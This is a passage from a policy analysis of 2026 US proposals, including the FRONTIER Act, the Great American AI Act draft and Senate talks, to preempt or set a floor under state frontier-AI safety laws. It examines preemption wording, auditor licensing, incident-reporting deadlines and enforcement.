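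Developers that also sell in Europe would still have more than one regulator under a federal ceiling. According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, and its code of practice sets reporting deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. A federal law limited to frontier models would also leave in place the state rules on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, which make up much of what people call a patchwork.

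Thierer also favors federal control because, he argues, state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available in Washington. He proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, oversee frontier safety. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, so it is far better placed than a state agency to judge how dangerous a model is. But under the state laws, officials mostly check whether a company has published its framework, followed it and reported incidents, which takes less inside knowledge.

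OpenAI, which has a great deal at stake, wants uniform rules but does not oppose state lawmaking. Its paper *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* proposes national rules that build on the "emerging consensus" in state laws, and it encourages states to keep developing "harmonized frontier safety laws" in the meantime.

### Whether the laws will drift apart

Supporters of preemption have a better case about the future than about the present. The three state laws in 2026 are similar, but state laws could diverge by 2030, and developers might then face real conflicts that Congress would find harder to undo.

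The usual evidence for a harmful patchwork is the number of bills. Thierer told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. That figure includes AI-related bills on any subject and counts proposals rather than laws. Far fewer bills address frontier safety. CSIS compared six from the states, three of which have become law.

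The statutes themselves are better evidence. New York's new office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, without new legislation. California reviews its definitions every year, and if it changed its computing threshold while the other states kept theirs, the laws would start to cover different companies. Michigan's pending bill would cover developers based on their spending instead of computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for a model and $100 million for a developer's models over a year. It could therefore cover cheaper models that the other states' laws do not. If Michigan or another state also adopted its own standards for auditors, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same practices.

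So far, though, the states have moved closer together more often than apart. Thierer quoted Hochul as saying that "it's hard when one state has a set of rules" and other states have theirs. Three months later she signed the RAISE Act, on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to match most of California's text. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", giving other legislatures a version that industry had already come to accept. R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* predicted that without a federal framework, 2026 would bring a flood of more confusing and costly rules. On frontier safety that year, New York aligned its law with California's, and Illinois enacted the only new law. The convergence has limits, because Illinois added a substantial duty that the other two states had considered and dropped.

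State rules may diverge, but letting states experiment is valuable while Congress does not act. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, is a prominent defender of states' freedom to experiment. The experiments have already been of some use to Congress, since the House's 2026 discussion draft has the same core elements as the state laws and borrows a model of independent verification from Virginia and Connecticut.

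Critics reply that this is not the kind of experiment Justice Louis Brandeis had in mind when he praised states for trying out policies "without risk to the rest of the nation". According to an essay in Lawfare, a carelessly designed state rule for a general-purpose technology easily affects people elsewhere. Thierer also cites the law professor Dan Burk, who pointed out in a 1997 article on internet regulation that once online services follow the strictest state's rule, no state can try a lighter one. Likewise, if every developer in the Monday example works to a 72-hour deadline, California will never learn how well a 15-day deadline would have worked.

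States can still learn whether the stricter rules are worth having, and the first evidence is due soon. California's emergency office must start publishing anonymized yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed in January 2027. New York's reports begin a year later, and Illinois's begin in January 2029, a year after its audits start. If Congress overrides the state laws before these reports are published, it will have to decide on deadlines and audits without most of that evidence.

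## What would the federal bills of 2026 put in place of state rules?

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. A year later, a bipartisan group in the House offered to write the three frontier laws into federal law if the states stopped making such rules.

The White House made its own proposal in between, in March 2026, when Trump's advisers delivered the legislative framework that his December order had asked for. The framework claims that AI development is inherently interstate, which would make it a matter for Congress and not for the states. Even if the premise is right, it shows only that Congress may regulate AI development, not that states should keep out while Congress does nothing. States already regulate many businesses that operate nationwide.

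In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Charlie Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, that until then the administration had dealt with security risks from AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, officials began to talk about testing models before release, and a House Democrat agreed to sponsor a bill that included preemption.

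### The Great American AI Act

That Democrat was Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In early June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, published a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before it is introduced as a bill. Its frontier rules closely follow the state laws and include California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

The main addition was a system of licensed auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. CAISI would license these auditors, who would judge every six months whether a developer's safeguards were good enough and whether it had followed the rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million. State attorneys general could receive the reports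 and sue to enforce the federal rules.

In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on the use of AI, along with product liability and other generally applicable law. The draft would therefore remove the states' process rules, leave most of their outcome rules, and offer federal process rules in exchange. Roll Call reported that CAISI's authorities would also end after three years, at about the time states could again enforce their laws on development.

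Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and the office lists other laws as "preempted". Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. Either way, a state could no longer enforce its own law.

### How far "specifically regulating" reaches

Bullock writes that most AI safety advocates who opposed the draft would probably support it or stay neutral if it displaced only the three frontier laws. He doubts that courts would read it so narrowly. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". It is narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the subject. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase used in the federal spam email law, which covers a state law only if it names the subject in its text. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in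 practice.

His main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case from 2012 about another California law on pigs. Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse, and argued that a ban on sales did not regulate slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise any state could get around the federal law by regulating the meat instead of the slaughterhouse. (California won the 2023 pork case, *Ross*, but no federal preemption clause was at issue there.)

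On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock lists a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, and some of California's privacy regulations. Trahan's office itself lists California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of its SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content.

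Chatbot laws are harder to classify. Suppose a state bans companies from offering a companion chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, the law affects only the finished product and would probably survive. But if filters keep missing harmful replies and only retraining the model will stop them, the law in practice regulates how the developer trains the model, even though its text covers only offering a chatbot. A court that followed *Harris* could then strike it down.

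The state could reasonably answer that the draft expressly protects laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products, and that this law leaves the method to the company. It would also be odd if the law's validity depended on whether filters worked in a given year. Lawyers disagree about the outcome. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says that laws on companion bots would be unaffected, while the Future of Privacy Forum finds the line hard to draw where a law requires changes to training. Bullock lists Idaho's chatbot law among those that the draft might or might not override. His argument is a persuasive warning about the wording, but *Harris* doesn't settle the matter because the meat statute's clause was broader than the draft's.

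### The FRONTIER Act

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the sponsors' approach. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with four cosponsors. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the draft's frontier rules, drops most of its other provisions and rewrites the preemption clause.

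| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules barred | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of the bar | Three years | No end date |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
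| Federal whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

A middle tier of developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Their auditors need no federal license and check only whether the company followed its own framework. The largest companies' auditors are licensed and must also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

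A bad verdict from the auditor has limited consequences. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about the problems, and the auditor has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must then report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire the auditor, grant access or file the reports, but none for leaving its safeguards inadequate. The bill directs the Under Secretary's office to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could close part of this gap.

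The bill goes well beyond process in one provision, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or in-house use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. None of the three frontier laws gives a state official this power.

### What section 9 removes

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act sorts state laws by subject, whereas the draft sorted them by the stage of a model's life cycle. States may not "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and reports of safety incidents to government. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own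 use of AI.

The chatbot law would fare much better under this bill. Section 9 would not preempt a rule about encouraging self-harm, even if compliance required retraining a model, because the rule does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. If the law protected minors, the bill would expressly preserve it.

Whether the bill displaces the three frontier laws depends largely on the word "new". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause bans states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which fits that aim. But a state could argue that a duty already in force when the bill passes is not new. King, who supports the bill, says it takes precedence over "new state laws". If Congress wants to displace the existing statutes, it could avoid years of litigation by naming them.

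Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. If section 9 does preempt the existing state laws, developers could spend months with no enforceable duty, state or federal, to follow a framework.

The clause may also leave states more room to regulate than its sponsors intend. A state could not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But a direct safety requirement, such as the shutdown capability in California's vetoed SB 1047, does not obviously count as disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Read literally, the bill would preempt the lighter duties that states have enacted but still allow stricter ones that they have rejected. A developer would argue that a stricter state law obstructs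 the federal scheme, and might win on conflict preemption.

The bill also preempts state law outside section 9. It gives licensed auditors immunity from suits under state law if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could still sue the developer under ordinary state law.

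The narrower clause won over some critics. Congresswoman Lori Trahan said in a release that her office had worked with the consumer group Public Knowledge on its objections, and the group now supports the bill. Bullock, who thought the draft would do more harm than good unless it changed, now rates the bill well above any earlier AI safety bill, according to King. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

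### The case for a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state rules for the three subjects it covers. Its sponsors defend this mainly by arguing that rules should be uniform. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promises developers "a single, clear national standard" in its July release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government op-ed about the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan acknowledge the states' "serious work" but add that AI risks "don't stop at state lines".

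Supporters can also point to federal expertise, an argument Bullock makes well although he opposed the draft's preemption. He writes that xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke licenses and set minimum standards, and no state can match its capacity for technical rulemaking.

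This is a strong argument for a federal law but a weak one for a ceiling, because under a floor Commerce could write the same rules and Illinois could still require more. It also assumes that Commerce would do the job well. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no funding for the new Under Secretary's office, and the fees it imposes on developers cover only the cost of registering them.

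It is also uncertain who the auditors would be. ARI argues that the government should do the checking at first because an independent private market does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent. King expects licensing to draw in engineers and insurance specialists, who would compete on their reputation for rigor. The two views predict opposite results from letting developers choose their own auditors, and which proves right would depend heavily on the bill's power to revoke licenses.

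A more practical defense of the ceiling is that it helps the bill win votes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, calls the bill imperfect but wants one "that can actually pass this Congress". It is unclear how many votes preemption would add. Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" when the draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

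### The case for a floor

Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling" just as new harms were emerging. His criticism reflects concerns about enforcement and about rules failing to keep up with those harms.

If the states lose their own rules, oversight would depend on how hard the federal government enforces its own. The sponsors reply that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, even if the administration did not. That is a real safeguard that many preemption proposals lack. But the states would be enforcing standards written by the Commerce Department. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and it could resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding resolution. An administration could therefore protect a company from a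 state's case by suing the company itself and settling cheaply.

The worry about frozen rules arises because AI laws have been much easier to pass in the states than in Congress. Bullock thinks the most important loss under the June draft would be the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as risks grow and become harder to deny. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft had an end date, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to return to the subject.

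King replies that the bill is designed to adapt because it leaves technical standards to auditors and regulations. The Under Secretary must also review the requirements for frameworks every year. But King criticizes the bill for letting the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but never lower it. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the federal rules would not cover it. Section 9 could also prevent a state from imposing disclosure or reporting duties on the model's developer, because it bars such duties for developers of any AI model, including those the federal rules don't cover.

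### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different deal. Courtney Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters on September 11 that they were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, and the courts would have a role in those decisions.

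The Senate draft's duty of care would require more of developers than either House text. A company could publish every required document and still breach that duty if it designed its model carelessly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

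*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

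The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, does not preempt state law. It is neither an act of Congress nor a regulation issued under one, so a company that complies with it must still obey SB 53.

### The move toward a floor

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a copy of her release from Targeted News Service. The update would keep state rules that are stronger than the federal ones. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would do the same, according to its outline. This is a large change for Trahan, who defended a single national standard in June and July.

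A federal floor would leave courts to decide which state rules are stronger. A 24-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 72-hour one. An Illinois audit that covers more of a company's practices than the federal audit, but uses auditors without a federal license, is harder to rank. Congress will have to specify in the final wording whether states may add different duties or only tighten the federal ones.

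The July version of the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats are due to control. Democrats will choose which bills get a vote, and that favors a federal floor. But they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the signature of a president who wants federal rules to override the states'.
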